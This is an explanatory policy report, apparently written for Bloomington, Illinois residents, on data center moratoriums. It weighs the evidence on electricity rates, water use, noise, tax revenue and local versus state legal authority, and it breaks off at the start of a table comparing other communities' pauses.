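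In a later report, ESIG and the consulting firm Brattle modeled a 500-megawatt customer joining a 3,000-megawatt utility under dozens of scenarios. Other customers' rates fell about 6% in the best case and rose about 9% in the worst, according to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, an interview with two of the report's writers. The result depended mainly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the customer used as much power as it had promised, and what its contract required it to pay.

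### Rehn and Tietz on rates

Tietz suggested at the panel that grid improvements for data centers could ultimately lower rates in some circumstances. Rehn agreed this was possible but thought it unlikely here. He said the explanation "does not hold valid in a case where you have capacity constraints like we ..."

Good historical evidence supports Tietz. Watten and colleagues estimated that each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered its residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. That came to a 6% reduction for the average customer between 2019 and 2024.

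A simple comparison of states could have misled Watten and colleagues, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore used the length of each state's highways in the 1947 interstate plan to predict where data centers would go. The planners couldn't have had data centers in mind, so the routes help separate the effect of data centers from developers' reasons for choosing a state. One weakness is that highways also attract warehouses and factories that buy electricity, although the researchers adjusted for each state's population and economic output.

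Osaka's *There's a reason electricity prices are rising. And it's not data centers* describes an earlier study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle that found a similar pattern. Electricity demand in North Dakota grew by almost 40% between 2019 and 2024, partly because of data centers, while prices there fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation. In California, demand fell slightly and prices rose by more than 6 cents. Alabama Power filed to cut rates by $160 million in 2027, an average of $100 per customer, and credited the cut mainly to data center revenue, according to *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, an article by the advocacy group Life:Powered.

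Tietz's organization paid for a review of more than 10 studies by the consulting firm E3. The Data Center Coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026) summarizes it as finding no historical evidence that data centers were raising residential costs. But E3 also attributed to data centers about half of a recent jump in capacity prices in PJM, the grid that serves northern Illinois and all or part of a dozen other states. E3 had little reason to exaggerate this effect in an industry-funded review, so the finding deserves some weight.

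Most of the historical evidence on electricity prices ends in 2024, just before prices began rising faster, so it is a limited guide to how a new data center would affect prices in Bloomington in 2028. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026) reports that residential prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast in 2025. It attributes the increases to several regional pressures, of which demand is only one.

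More recent estimates show increases, though often small ones. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania compared prices at 42 utilities with their estimate of what prices would have been without the data centers added between 2020 and 2025. Those centers added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to residential prices, or about 4% of the total increase, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. A home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more each month. The increases came from colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. The researchers found no clear increase from the major technology companies' own centers.

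Rehn and Watten disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Watten and colleagues' explanation for falling prices holds only if companies can build new power plants and lines without serious constraints, and Watten's team warns that a shortage could make prices rise instead. The main question in the dispute between Rehn and Tietz is therefore whether the grid serving Bloomington is short of capacity.

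### Is the local grid short of capacity?

Every year MISO holds an auction where suppliers can buy any capacity they still need. The summer price in the region that includes central Illinois fell from $666.50 per megawatt-day in 2025 to $424.30 in 2026, Utility Dive reported, because supply grew faster than demand. More than half of the newly built capacity was solar. The region's price averages $126.19 over the whole planning year, according to MISO (2026), and is $35.97 in winter.

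Capacity for a household that adds 3 kilowatts to summer peak demand would cost about $138 a year at the new average price. It would have cost about $238 at the previous year's price, which was as high as $217 per megawatt-day. Actual bills change by less than this difference because most suppliers own their capacity or arrange it before the auction.

Rehn's claim about capacity constraints was therefore weaker in August than it would have been a year earlier, but it wasn't wrong. A summer price almost 12 times the winter price means capacity is still valuable on hot days. In January, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the grid, rated MISO at "high risk" of power outages in 2028. It later said the risk would be normal through 2030 if 25,000 megawatts of fast-tracked capacity came online as planned, but warned that these projects could face delays.

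State agencies, also worried about supply, proposed delaying the closure of 11 fossil fuel plants to meet growing demand, according to NPR Illinois' *'Time is up'* (2026). The delay could help keep prices down but also increase pollution and slow progress on the state's climate goals.

A project's effect on electricity prices depends largely on its size. Suppliers offered 141,000 megawatts of capacity in MISO's summer auction. A 50-megawatt data center in Bloomington would need less than 0.04% of that, too little to raise the price noticeably. Dozens of hyperscale centers across the region could raise it a lot, and Bloomington residents would pay the higher price even if none of the centers was nearby.

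Many of the alarming figures in Illinois come from the PJM grid, not from MISO, the grid that serves Bloomington. Actual and expected data center demand raised PJM's costs by $13 billion over two auctions, and higher supply costs have added an average of $12 a month to bills in northern Illinois, according to CBS News' *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion*. MISO's summer capacity price also rose steeply, from $30 per megawatt-day in 2024 to $666.50 in 2025, and Ameren Illinois customers' bills rose by roughly 18% to 22% that summer. The PJM figures don't show how much of that increase data centers caused.

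### The *Nature Energy* study

In August, Tietz agreed that data centers should pay their fair share, but said that utilities, not data centers, decide how to divide the costs. (Utilities also need regulators to approve their rates.) In November, researchers at Cornell University published a study in *Nature Energy* of how utilities had divided those costs in practice.

An analysis covered demand and infrastructure projects on four major grids from 2020 to 2025, along with about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. Annual spending on that infrastructure rose from $2 billion to $34.2 billion, and data centers were responsible for $8.25 billion of the 2025 total, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. Data centers paid $3.12 billion of that $8.25 billion, or 38%, and other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion, according to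 Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*.

The researchers blamed formulas that divide costs according to past electricity use. A data center that hasn't opened yet has no past use, so existing customers pay for much of the new line that will serve it.

Households did even worse than those figures suggest. They caused just under $3.5 billion of the 2025 costs but were billed more than $16 billion. Even if they had paid the entire $5.13 billion that data centers didn't, that would explain only about two-fifths of the extra $12.5 billion. The rest must have come from costs that other kinds of customers caused, so charging data centers in full would help households but leave most of the overcharge in place.

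The study also found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 15% in Virginia, almost 17% around Dallas and almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. Bills don't rise by the same percentage, because the wholesale price is only part of a bill. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) found a smaller average effect nationwide, 2% to 6%, using a model of which power plants run in each hour.

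Energy costs strained rural households more than urban ones. CBS News said rural energy costs rose up to 76% more than those in cities. Kantra says more precisely that the share of households spending over 6% of their income on energy rose 76% more in rural areas. That figure is about how many households are under strain, so it doesn't mean that a typical rural bill rose 76% more.

These findings contradict Watten and colleagues less directly than they seem to. A data center could pay too little for a new transmission line and still take over part of the cost of existing lines from other customers. The Cornell figures are also more recent and cover new grid projects and wholesale prices, while Watten and colleagues looked at the average price customers paid for electricity, with all costs included.

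A study of Texas suggests that better rules for paying for transmission lines would address only part of the increase in household electricity costs. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models what would happen if developers built 371 announced projects, totaling 38,900 megawatts, by 2030. In one representative case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase came from wholesale prices and one-third from transmission. When the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

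That is an argument for making data centers supply new power as well as pay for their own lines, as the POWER Act would. Jurgens mentioned the same idea after the panel, in WGLT's *More data center deliberation to come in Bloomington-Normal* (2026), and added that data centers in other states could affect energy prices in central Illinois. The Cornell researchers found that customers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania were helping to pay for grid projects tied to data centers in Virginia. Bloomington's moratorium can keep a data center off a particular site, but it gives residents very little protection from higher electric bills.

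### Water

Bloomington gets its water from two reservoirs north of the city, Lake Bloomington and Evergreen Lake. Creeks feed both, so the supply falls during long dry spells like the recent drought that residents mentioned in March.

Developers often answer concerns about water by promising closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid recirculates past the servers. Rehn objected that the term is so broad that people can't tell from it what happens at a site. The liquid carries heat away from the servers, and that heat then has to leave the building through air or water.

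USC's *Data centers guide* (2026) explains the second step by comparing it with a home air conditioner. A compressor and fans can release the heat into the outside air, which takes electricity but almost no water. The system can instead evaporate water to carry the heat away. Both systems can have a closed loop next to the servers, so the important question for a developer is what cools that loop.

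Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A data center cooled entirely by evaporation would therefore lose about 1.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, plus whatever it flushed out to keep minerals from building up. Actual averages can be much lower, since many centers evaporate water only in hot weather or not at all. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its data centers averaged 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour.

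| Size of data center | Gallons per day, all evaporative | Gallons per day at Microsoft's average | Gallons per day, dry cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 megawatts | 48,000 | 9,500 | Near zero |
| 50 megawatts | 475,000 | 95,000 | Near zero |
| 100 megawatts | 950,000 | 190,000 | Near zero |
| 1,800 megawatts | 17 million | 3.4 million | Near zero |

Bloomington uses an average of 10 million gallons of water a day. A 5-megawatt data center would add less than half a percent to that, even with the most water-intensive kind of cooling. A 100-megawatt center could add almost 10%, and an evaporatively cooled center the size of Joliet's would need as much water as the whole city uses on its day of highest demand.

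The Joliet developer doesn't plan to use evaporative cooling. It said the project would need water only to get the cooling system running, according to CBS News' *Joliet City Council approves plans for Illinois' largest data center*. In Shaw Local's *'You sold us out'* (2026), Guy Danskine of Equinix, which is building a data center near Minooka, said some centers use no more water than a typical office building. Both claims are plausible for dry cooling, but they don't apply to every data center with a closed loop.

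Fort Worth, Texas, offers a model for clearer wording. A city commission there recommended "non-evaporative, closed-loop cooling systems," according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. The water savings come from avoiding evaporation. However, dry cooling generally uses more electricity, especially on hot days, when capacity on MISO's grid is most expensive. That may be a reasonable trade for Bloomington, which has two reservoirs and a history of drought, since it can buy power from 15 states but can't easily get more water.

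### Noise and diesel exhaust

The audience grumbled when Brown described visiting a data center in Aurora, where he said the noise topped 90 decibels on a walking trail 200 feet away. WGLT reported that noise above 70 decibels "is considered unsafe."

The 70-decibel claim leaves out how long someone hears the noise. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency identified 70 decibels, averaged over 24 hours a day for many years, as a level that would protect people's hearing. For workers, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends no more than 85 decibels over an eight-hour day and halves the time for every 3 decibels above that, which limits exposure at 90 decibels to about two and a half hours. The noise at the Aurora site would endanger the hearing of someone who lived on the trail, but not of someone who walked past for five minutes.

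Brown's reading is harder to judge. Ninety decibels is roughly as loud as a lawn mower up close, which would be unusual at 200 feet. He may have visited while generators were running, or his meter may have given full weight to low-pitched sounds, which most noise standards discount. A single reading is a good reason to ask for a proper sound study, but it can't show what neighbors of a data center usually hear.

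If the reading was accurate and typical, distance alone might not solve the problem. Bloomington's draft rules would require a separation of 1,000 feet. Sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 90 decibels at 200 feet would still be about 76 at 1,000 feet. It could be louder if the noise came from a long row of cooling units.

Most neighbors would hear far less than that, and their main concern would be sleep. A steady hum of 50 decibels outside a bedroom window is far too quiet to damage hearing, but it can keep people awake, and a data center hums all night. People may also feel or hear low-pitched noise indoors when an ordinary sound reading looks acceptable. The Fort Worth commission recommended a pilot study of low-pitched noise, which suggests that officials there didn't think they had enough evidence yet.

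Backup generators add noise and exhaust. A 50-megawatt center might have 20 or more diesel generators, each about the size of a shipping container. Their exhaust contains fine particles, which can harm the heart and lungs, and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Federal rules generally allow emergency generators to run up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, and without limit in an emergency. A hundred hours is about 1% of the year, so the effect on neighbors depends heavily on whether the generators are used only for backup.

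State lawmakers are still arguing over whether data centers may run diesel generators to stay online around the clock, one of the disputes holding up the POWER Act, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*.

Running generators could also lower electric bills, but neighbors would be exposed to the exhaust. The Cornell team found that data centers could reduce the need for grid upgrades by drawing less power from the grid for 22 peak hours a year. They could do this by moving computing work to another region. A center that switched to diesel instead would release exhaust on some of the hottest days of summer, when smog is often at its worst.

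### Tax revenue and jobs

The best argument for allowing a data center is that many of its costs spread beyond the city where it is built. If customers across a region pay for data centers wherever companies build them, a city that refuses one may still pay part of the cost and receive none of the tax revenue. Jurgens said after the panel that supporters make a version of this argument when they warn that cities in other states will take the tax benefits if Illinois doesn't.

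The revenue could be large. Hillwood, the developer of a 795-acre project in Joliet, says the project would generate $2.1 billion over 30 years, or $70 million a year (Shaw Local, *Lawsuit challenges zoning, approval process for Joliet data center*, 2026). In Grayslake, north of Chicago, the village and the developer of an $18 billion project estimate $1.4 billion in property tax over 20 years, also $70 million a year (Fox 32 Chicago, *Lake County residents fight $18B data center project in court*). Both forecasts come from people who want the projects to go ahead, and residents are suing to block both projects.

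CBS News reported that the project could bring Joliet $2 billion, but Shaw Local specified that the total covers all taxing bodies, including schools. The city government would get much less than that, because school districts usually take the largest share of an Illinois property tax bill.

A project in Bloomington would probably be smaller too. Joliet's estimate works out to about $39,000 a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 50-megawatt center would bring in $1.9 million a year for all local taxing bodies combined, and a 5-megawatt center less than $200,000. Illinois doesn't tax movable business equipment as property, so the servers, which can cost more than the building, add nothing to the property tax bill.

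Homeowners could benefit even if local governments didn't spend any more. Mike Carpenter, a real estate professional in DeKalb, argued in Shaw Local's report that a larger industrial tax base could hold property taxes steady or reduce them. For example, if local taxing bodies collect $100 million from property with a taxable value of $2 billion, the rate is 5%, and the owner of a home with a taxable value of $75,000 pays $3,750. If a data center adds $100 million in taxable value and the total collected stays the same, the rate falls to 4.76% and the homeowner pays $3,571, saving $179 a year. If the taxing bodies collect more, the saving shrinks, but schools and other services get more money.

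Zellner said at the panel that a data center should also provide enough revenue for a town to hire its own independent professionals to monitor it every year. In Bloomington, that revenue could pay for the compliance monitoring in the draft rules.

The jobs argument is good for construction workers but weaker for everyone else. Joliet officials expect 7,000 to 10,000 construction jobs but only 700 permanent ones, which is less than one permanent job per acre. The promised totals for the Grayslake project are hundreds of construction jobs and more than 1,000 permanent ones. At Joliet's ratio of permanent jobs to megawatts, a 50-megawatt center would employ about 20 people. That is more than a cornfield employs, but far fewer than the several thousand who work at Rivian's vehicle plant in Normal.

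The Cornell researchers were more optimistic, estimating that each 1,000 megawatts of data center capacity could support about 15,000 jobs across the economy, including 2,700 directly associated with data centers. The 2,700 figure is about seven times Joliet's ratio of permanent jobs to megawatts, so it may include kinds of work that Joliet's figure leaves out. Many of the other 12,300 jobs would be with suppliers and other businesses that might not be near Bloomington.

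### Illinois tax breaks

Since 2019, Illinois has offered tax exemptions to attract large data centers. The state pledged about $983 million in lifetime benefits to 27 data centers from 2020 to 2024, according to *Lawmakers, stakeholders are ready for summer of data center negotiations* (Hytrek, 2026). A later report, *Data centers emerging as key issue in Illinois governor's race* (NPR Illinois, 2026), estimates the total at $650 million or more for 34 projects. The two reports may count the benefits differently, so neither figure reliably measures what the state has given up so far.

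In June 2026, Governor JB Pritzker ordered the state to stop processing new data center tax break agreements from July 1. He had proposed a pause earlier in the year, and acted after the legislature failed to pass new regulations. *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements* (Miller, 2026) reported that the order angered the electricians' union. Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, said the order would send investment to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio without lowering anyone's utility bill, according to Bloomberg's *Illinois Governor Orders Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). Ohio is a less convincing example because its governor had paused a data center tax break program two days earlier.

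Pritzker's order doesn't affect agreements that companies made before July, and developers can still ask local governments for tax relief. A company that wanted to build in Bloomington couldn't get the state exemption for now, which gives it more reason to ask the city for help. Any local tax break would reduce the revenue that makes the project attractive. In the study's comparison of state incentives, California got back $180 in worker income for every dollar it spent, and Virginia got back $2, so a local tax break could easily be a poor bargain.

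In early December, after talks on the POWER Act stalled again, state Sen. Ram Villivalam filed a much shorter bill that would require data center developers to pay their host communities directly each year, CBS News reported. Each community would set the amount based on the center's electricity use and its effect on local infrastructure. Negotiators hope to have new language for the broader legislation by December 18.

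## What the city can and cannot control

Bloomington has much less power over land outside the city, and none over some of the things residents worry about most, such as electricity rates. It could collect the host payments in Villivalam's bill only from a data center inside the city, and the site that started the debate in the spring was outside it.

### Home rule and zoning

Under the Illinois Constitution, every municipality with more than 25,000 residents automatically has home rule. Home rule lets a municipality pass laws on its own "government and affairs," including public health and safety, without a state statute authorizing each one. Bloomington and Normal both qualify. Cook is the only Illinois county with home rule, so McLean County has only the powers that state law grants it.

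The moratorium, the 2025 standards and the draft rules all rely mainly on zoning, the power to decide where each use of land is allowed and under what conditions.

The legislature can limit home rule, but it has to do so expressly. The Illinois Supreme Court confirmed this in *Palm v. 2800 Lake Shore Drive Condominium Association* (2013), so a detailed state law doesn't displace a city's rules merely by covering the same subject.

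Home rule also covers only local matters. In *City of Des Plaines v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1976), the same court struck down a city noise ordinance because it thought noise pollution needed regional or statewide standards. Three years later, in *County of Cook v. John Sexton Contractors*, it let a home rule county enforce its zoning against a landfill that already had a state environmental permit. So Bloomington's noise limits would probably be safer legally as a condition of a zoning permit than as a separate noise law.

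### Land outside the boundary

An Illinois city can zone land up to 1.5 miles beyond its limits, but only where the county has no zoning of its own. The City of Mattoon says its moratorium covers that surrounding area. Effingham's 12-month pause on data centers and cryptocurrency mines does too, according to *City Council Approves Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). McLean County has its own zoning, so Bloomington can't extend its moratorium past the city limits, and the county decides what can be built just outside them.

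If an owner asks McLean County to rezone land within 1.5 miles of Bloomington, the city can file a written protest. The rezoning then needs votes from three-quarters of the county board, or 15 of its 20 members. A protest wouldn't affect a project on land the county had already zoned for manufacturing.

Annexation would put the land under Bloomington's zoning, including the moratorium. The owners generally have to ask for it, and the land has to touch the city. Without their consent, a city can annex only areas of 60 acres or less that it surrounds. Bloomington therefore couldn't annex a large farm just to keep a data center off it.

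City Manager Jeff Jurgens presumed that a company wanting city water would ask to be annexed, but said the city could not "just turn over an unlimited hose to our lakes," according to WGLT's *Bloomington city manager says public exploration of data center issue is only the beginning* (2026).

Bloomington and a developer would usually settle the terms in an annexation agreement, which can last up to 20 years and needs a two-thirds vote, or seven of the ten votes held by the mayor and nine council members. Joliet approved its 795-acre project this way, and the developer pledged $100 million for streets, sidewalks and other services, CBS News reported. A city can bargain at each approval a developer needs. In Yorkville, the developer of a 540-acre campus on unincorporated land needed annexation, rezoning and approval of its development plans, according to Shaw Local's *540-acre Project Steel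 data center in Yorkville taking shape, public hearing scheduled* (2025).

This bargaining power depends on the developer needing something from the city, and a data center might not need Bloomington's drinking water. A state law signed in August 2025 lets the Bloomington-Normal Water Reclamation District, which treats the area's sewage, sell treated wastewater to businesses within 50 miles. The district releases nearly 20 million gallons a day, and WGLT cites an estimate that a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day. The district is a separate government, so the city council couldn't veto a sale.

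Using wastewater or dry cooling would answer residents' main objection to a data center, that it would strain the reservoirs, but it would also remove the developer's best reason to accept Bloomington's terms.

### McLean County's rules

Until March 2026, McLean County's zoning would have allowed data centers on agricultural, commercial and manufacturing land. The county board then restricted them to the two manufacturing districts, M1 and M2, which cover little of the county, and each project there needs a special-use permit. Lea Cline, who chairs the board's land use committee, thought the change "sends a signal to developers that we are not very interested," according to WGLT's *Bloomington plans public conversation about data centers soon* (2026).

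The board added detailed standards on June 11 without discussion. They stopped short of a moratorium, but officials considered them tougher than those of most neighboring counties, according to WGLT's *McLean County Board approves restrictive data center zoning requirements* (2026). An applicant has to describe:

- how much water the center would use, where it would come from, and how it would affect local groundwater;
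- the volume, handling and disposal of wastewater;
- the amount and source of electricity, and efforts to reduce the strain on local equipment;
- the type, capacity and operating hours of backup power;
- effects on roads, emergency services and utilities, and how the owner would address them;
- how the owner would restore the site after closure, and the cost.

The owner must also provide any special training or equipment the local fire district needs and plant an evergreen screen set back 15 feet from the property line. WGLT's *McLean County ZBA sends more stringent data center rules to county board* (2026) gives more detail on these requirements.

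Most of the standards require information but set no limits. In March, Cline said the county left out specific water and cooling figures because they were too "dynamic," WGLT reported. The county board would have to decide whether the reported effects were acceptable.

The county will consider a hyperscale application, which Bloomington currently won't accept, but it might well refuse it. Cline said she had not yet spoken to a board member who was enthusiastic about a data center, although a couple were more open to small ones. That could change as board members change.

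### What a refused developer could try nearby

Normal is also closed to new data centers, probably through May 2027, because it extended its pause in September. *Normal to vote on 6-month data center moratorium* (Stock, 2026) reports that the first pause was to run through November 30, 2026, so that staff could study best practices and write standards. Mayor Chris Koos said no data center operator had contacted the town. Because Normal's pause has no size threshold, it would also block a 3-megawatt project that Bloomington would consider under its 2025 standards.

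A developer with a 50-megawatt project would still have several options:

| Option | Who decides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Build on county land already zoned for manufacturing | McLean County Board | Little suitable land |
| Ask the county to rezone farmland | McLean County Board | A city protest would raise the requirement to 15 of 20 votes |
| Ask a smaller town to annex a site | That town's council or village board | Limited water and utilities |
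| Cut the project to 5 megawatts | Bloomington staff, under the 2025 standards | Perhaps too small to be worth building |
| Build in another county | That county or a city in it | Pauses and local opposition |

The fourth option may have a loophole. A company could propose several 5-megawatt buildings on neighboring lots and call each one a separate facility. Whether that worked would depend on how the ordinance treats related projects.

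Tazewell County, to the west, may not be an easy alternative. Its board was due to vote on October 28 on a nine-month pause ending July 27, 2027, according to Northern Public Radio's *Tazewell County data center moratorium approval nears the finish line*. Pekin, mostly in that county, rejected a data center in March. Sangamon County, by contrast, approved a $500 million project, according to WGLT's *Bloomington refutes online reports of planned data center, plans public forums* (2026).

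A developer could also use the pause to look for support. *Consultant from Normal wants to diversify the data center discussion* (Howell and Stock, 2026) profiles Harrison Meece, who hopes to help bring a data center to McLean County "on the people's terms" and sees the moratoriums as a time to educate residents.

### What the POWER Act would do

The POWER Act would apply statewide, including on land that Bloomington can't zone. *Illinois’ Proposed POWER Act*, a guide by the law firm HeplerBroom, gives the bill's full name as the Protecting Our Water, Energy, and Ratepayers Act.

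A hyperscale center would need a Water Impact Permit from the Illinois Environmental Protection Agency, with public hearings and renewal every five years, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Comments*. At renewal, the state could reconsider the water use of a center that had already opened, which is harder for a city to do once it has granted a zoning permit. The bill as introduced called for quarterly water reports, but NPR Illinois described monthly and annual reports in November, so negotiators may have changed that requirement.

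Data centers would pay annual fees based on their peak electricity demand, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The money would go into two funds, one of them for public benefits and affordability. Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition's *ICJC introduces the POWER Act to protect ratepayers from data center impacts* (2026) says that fund would pay for help with energy bills, home efficiency upgrades, air monitoring and water infrastructure. The coalition, which backs the bill, also says backup generators could run only in true emergencies.

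Under an Illinois bill, data center companies would have to supply new renewable energy and sign community benefits agreements. They would also have to follow drinking water protection plans and use efficient cooling, according to Axios' *Illinois bill pushes data center accountability* (2026).

### Why it has not passed

The House held four hearings on the bill in the spring, but Rep. Carol Ammons, who chairs the House Energy and Environment Committee, said lawmakers needed at least one more. They would not finish by the May 31 deadline, according to Shaw Local's *POWER Act data center regulation won’t move forward this spring* (2026).

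More hearings might not have been enough to pass the bill. Industry groups, unions and local officials opposed it over jobs and tax revenue, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Advocates rally at Illinois Capitol for data center power bill*. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch said in Hytrek's report that a much simpler proposal, to pause the state's tax incentives, "wasn't even close" to having enough support among House Democrats. Rep. Ann Williams was more hopeful about the bill, noting that the state's big energy laws of 2021 and 2025 had also failed in the spring and passed later.

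The legislature held its fall veto session on November 17–19 and December 1–3. A Senate committee discussed the bill in the first week without voting, and talks broke down in the second. Asked what issues remained, House sponsor Robyn Gabel said "everything," CBS News reported. The disputes included diesel generators, water use, community benefits agreements, and how much data centers should adjust their electricity use to help the grid.

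Villivalam's bill was 48 pages long, compared with 638 for the POWER Act. It left out many of the water and energy provisions that had divided negotiators and required state agencies to study those subjects. Governor JB Pritzker's office said the bill did not match his principles. The Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition responded by calling for a statewide moratorium until lawmakers passed a comprehensive law, and Rep. Laura Faver Dias introduced a moratorium bill. The two bills came too late in the week to pass both chambers.

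*Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) reports that the lame-duck session in January is the last chance to pass the current bill. A new General Assembly takes office on January 13, 2027, and sponsors would then have to start again.

One advantage of January is a lower vote threshold. Under the Illinois Constitution, a bill that passes after May 31 needs three-fifths of each chamber to take effect before the following June. From January 1, a simple majority is enough, which cuts the votes needed in the House from 71 to 60.

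### Would state law override Bloomington's rules?

As introduced, the POWER Act would probably add to Bloomington's rules rather than replace them. WGLT reported in July that the bill did not appear to address local bans. The Illinois State Association of Counties opposes the bill and labels it a mandate, but its bill tracker, *HYPERSCALE DATA CENTERS* (2026), leaves the "Authority Preemption?" field blank. The blank field is weak evidence, but it is consistent with WGLT's report. Unless the bill expressly limits home rule, Bloomington could keep stricter rules.

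The final version could differ because negotiators are still rewriting it. Illinois lawmakers have overridden local zoning for energy projects before. In January 2023, also in a lame-duck session, they passed a law that stops counties from refusing wind and solar farms that meet state standards. Cline said McLean County still had "total control" over data center applications, but no longer had it over wind and solar. Developers would benefit from a similar law for data centers, and Mayor Dan Brady, who wants to keep control local, would have reason to fight it.

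Another bill would give some of the council's power to voters. HB 5755, posted on the Illinois General Assembly website, would let residents petition for a referendum on a city's approval of a data center site, giving opponents a second chance to stop a project. The bill's summary describes no similar vote for supporters if a city rejects a site.

### Electricity rates and other state and federal matters

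Cline said the county's role was to regulate land use, "not to regulate the broader data center industry itself." Bloomington has more legal power than the county, but it can't decide what Ameren Illinois charges.

| Matter | Who decides | What Bloomington can do |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for local electric wires | Illinois Commerce Commission | Take part in Ameren's rate cases |
| Wholesale power and high-voltage transmission | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves MISO's rules | Submit comments |
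| Exhaust from generators | Illinois EPA, under state and federal clean air laws | Control placement and testing hours through zoning |
| Treated wastewater | Bloomington-Normal Water Reclamation District | Negotiate with the district |
| Water from the city's reservoirs | Bloomington | Refuse, limit or charge for service to new sites |

The Illinois Commerce Commission could do more about local utility bills than the city's moratorium can, because it could approve terms that make large customers pay for the equipment built to serve them. The city council can't decide how Ameren divides the cost of that equipment, or order the utility to refuse service to a data center that the county has approved.

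### How long a pause can last under federal law

The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. A land-use rule can count as a taking if it is severe enough, even when the owner keeps the land.

The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, from 1981 to 1984, while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them money because they had lost all use of their property during that time.

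The US Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends. He also worried that automatic compensation would push officials to rush their planning. He wrote that courts should judge each case by the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the kind of government action.

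Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He saw little difference between banning all use of land for years and taking a lease on it, which the government would have to pay for.

Stevens added that any moratorium longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism." But the Court accepted the trial court's finding that 32 months was not unreasonable for the Tahoe plan, so one year is not a fixed limit.

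If it runs its full term, Bloomington's moratorium will last 30 months, two months less than Tahoe's. It will reach one year in late May 2027. Of the three extensions proposed, only the six-month one would have kept the total to about a year.

Bloomington's restriction is much milder than Tahoe's. Owners can still farm, build a warehouse if the zoning allows it, or apply to build a small data center. If a tract inside the city is worth $2.4 million as farmland and $8 million to a data center developer, the moratorium delays the extra $5.6 million by up to 30 months. At 6% interest, the full delay would cost the owner about $760,000, less than 10% of the higher price. Courts have often rejected takings claims over much larger losses.

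An owner just outside the city would have an even weaker case, because the moratorium doesn't apply there. If the city refuses to annex the land, the owner has the same rights as before.

Bloomington would have more trouble justifying the moratorium's length. The Tahoe agency was planning for a lake basin in two states, whereas Bloomington has only one set of zoning rules to finish. A judge might accept that the city needed time to finish the draft, hire experts and see what the state did, but two years with no further hearings or drafts would be difficult to defend. Another extension of more than two months would also make the moratorium longer than the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Tahoe-Sierra*.

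### Illinois law on pauses and bans

No general Illinois statute sets a maximum length for a city's zoning moratorium. Courts presume that zoning is valid, so a challenger would have to show that Bloomington's moratorium was arbitrary or had no real connection to public welfare.

Illinois courts judge zoning disputes partly by factors from *La Salle National Bank v. County of Cook* (1957), including how nearby land is used and whether the public benefit justifies the owner's loss. *Sinclair Pipe Line v. Village of Richton Park* (1960) added two more factors, the community's need for the proposed use and how carefully the community has planned its land use. The planning factor would help Bloomington if the city used the moratorium to plan.

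A developer who had already spent heavily might instead claim a right to build under the old rules. In *1350 Lake Shore Associates v. Healey* (2006), the Illinois Supreme Court explained that owners have no general right to keep their current zoning, but they can gain a right to build under it if they make substantial commitments in good faith because a permit seems likely. Jurgens told WGLT that the city had advised interested companies that it first needed to learn what the community thought. A company that heard this would struggle to show that it had expected a permit.

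A permanent ban is legally riskier than a pause. WGLT reported Cline's view that state law prevents a county from completely banning a legal industry through zoning, and that she expected the county to lose if it tried. She did not name a statute or case. Her point also applies less clearly to Bloomington, a home rule city with powers that McLean County lacks.

Those powers can support a ban in some circumstances. In *Kalodimos v. Village of Morton Grove* (1984), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a home rule village's ban on handguns. The US Supreme Court later held that such bans violate the Second Amendment, but data centers have no comparable protection. *Kalodimos* wasn't a zoning case, however, so a developer could still argue that excluding a lawful business from the whole city was unreasonable.

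Brady doubted that the city's lawyers could settle the question without new legislation, WGLT reported. When Illinois legalized recreational cannabis in 2019, the law specifically allowed municipalities to prohibit cannabis businesses. A similar provision in the POWER Act would remove most of the doubt about whether cities can prohibit data centers.

Until then, a size limit would be easier to defend than a complete ban because it would still allow smaller data centers. The draft rules could face the same legal problem if the city has no M-2 land far enough from homes, because a developer could argue that they ban hyperscale centers in practice.

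## What other places did with their pauses

The rules a community adopts during a pause may matter more to developers than the pause itself, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients. But not every pause leads to rules. The table shows where six pauses stood in early December 2026.

| Place | Length | Size threshold | Exemptions | Outcome |
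|---|---|---|---|---|
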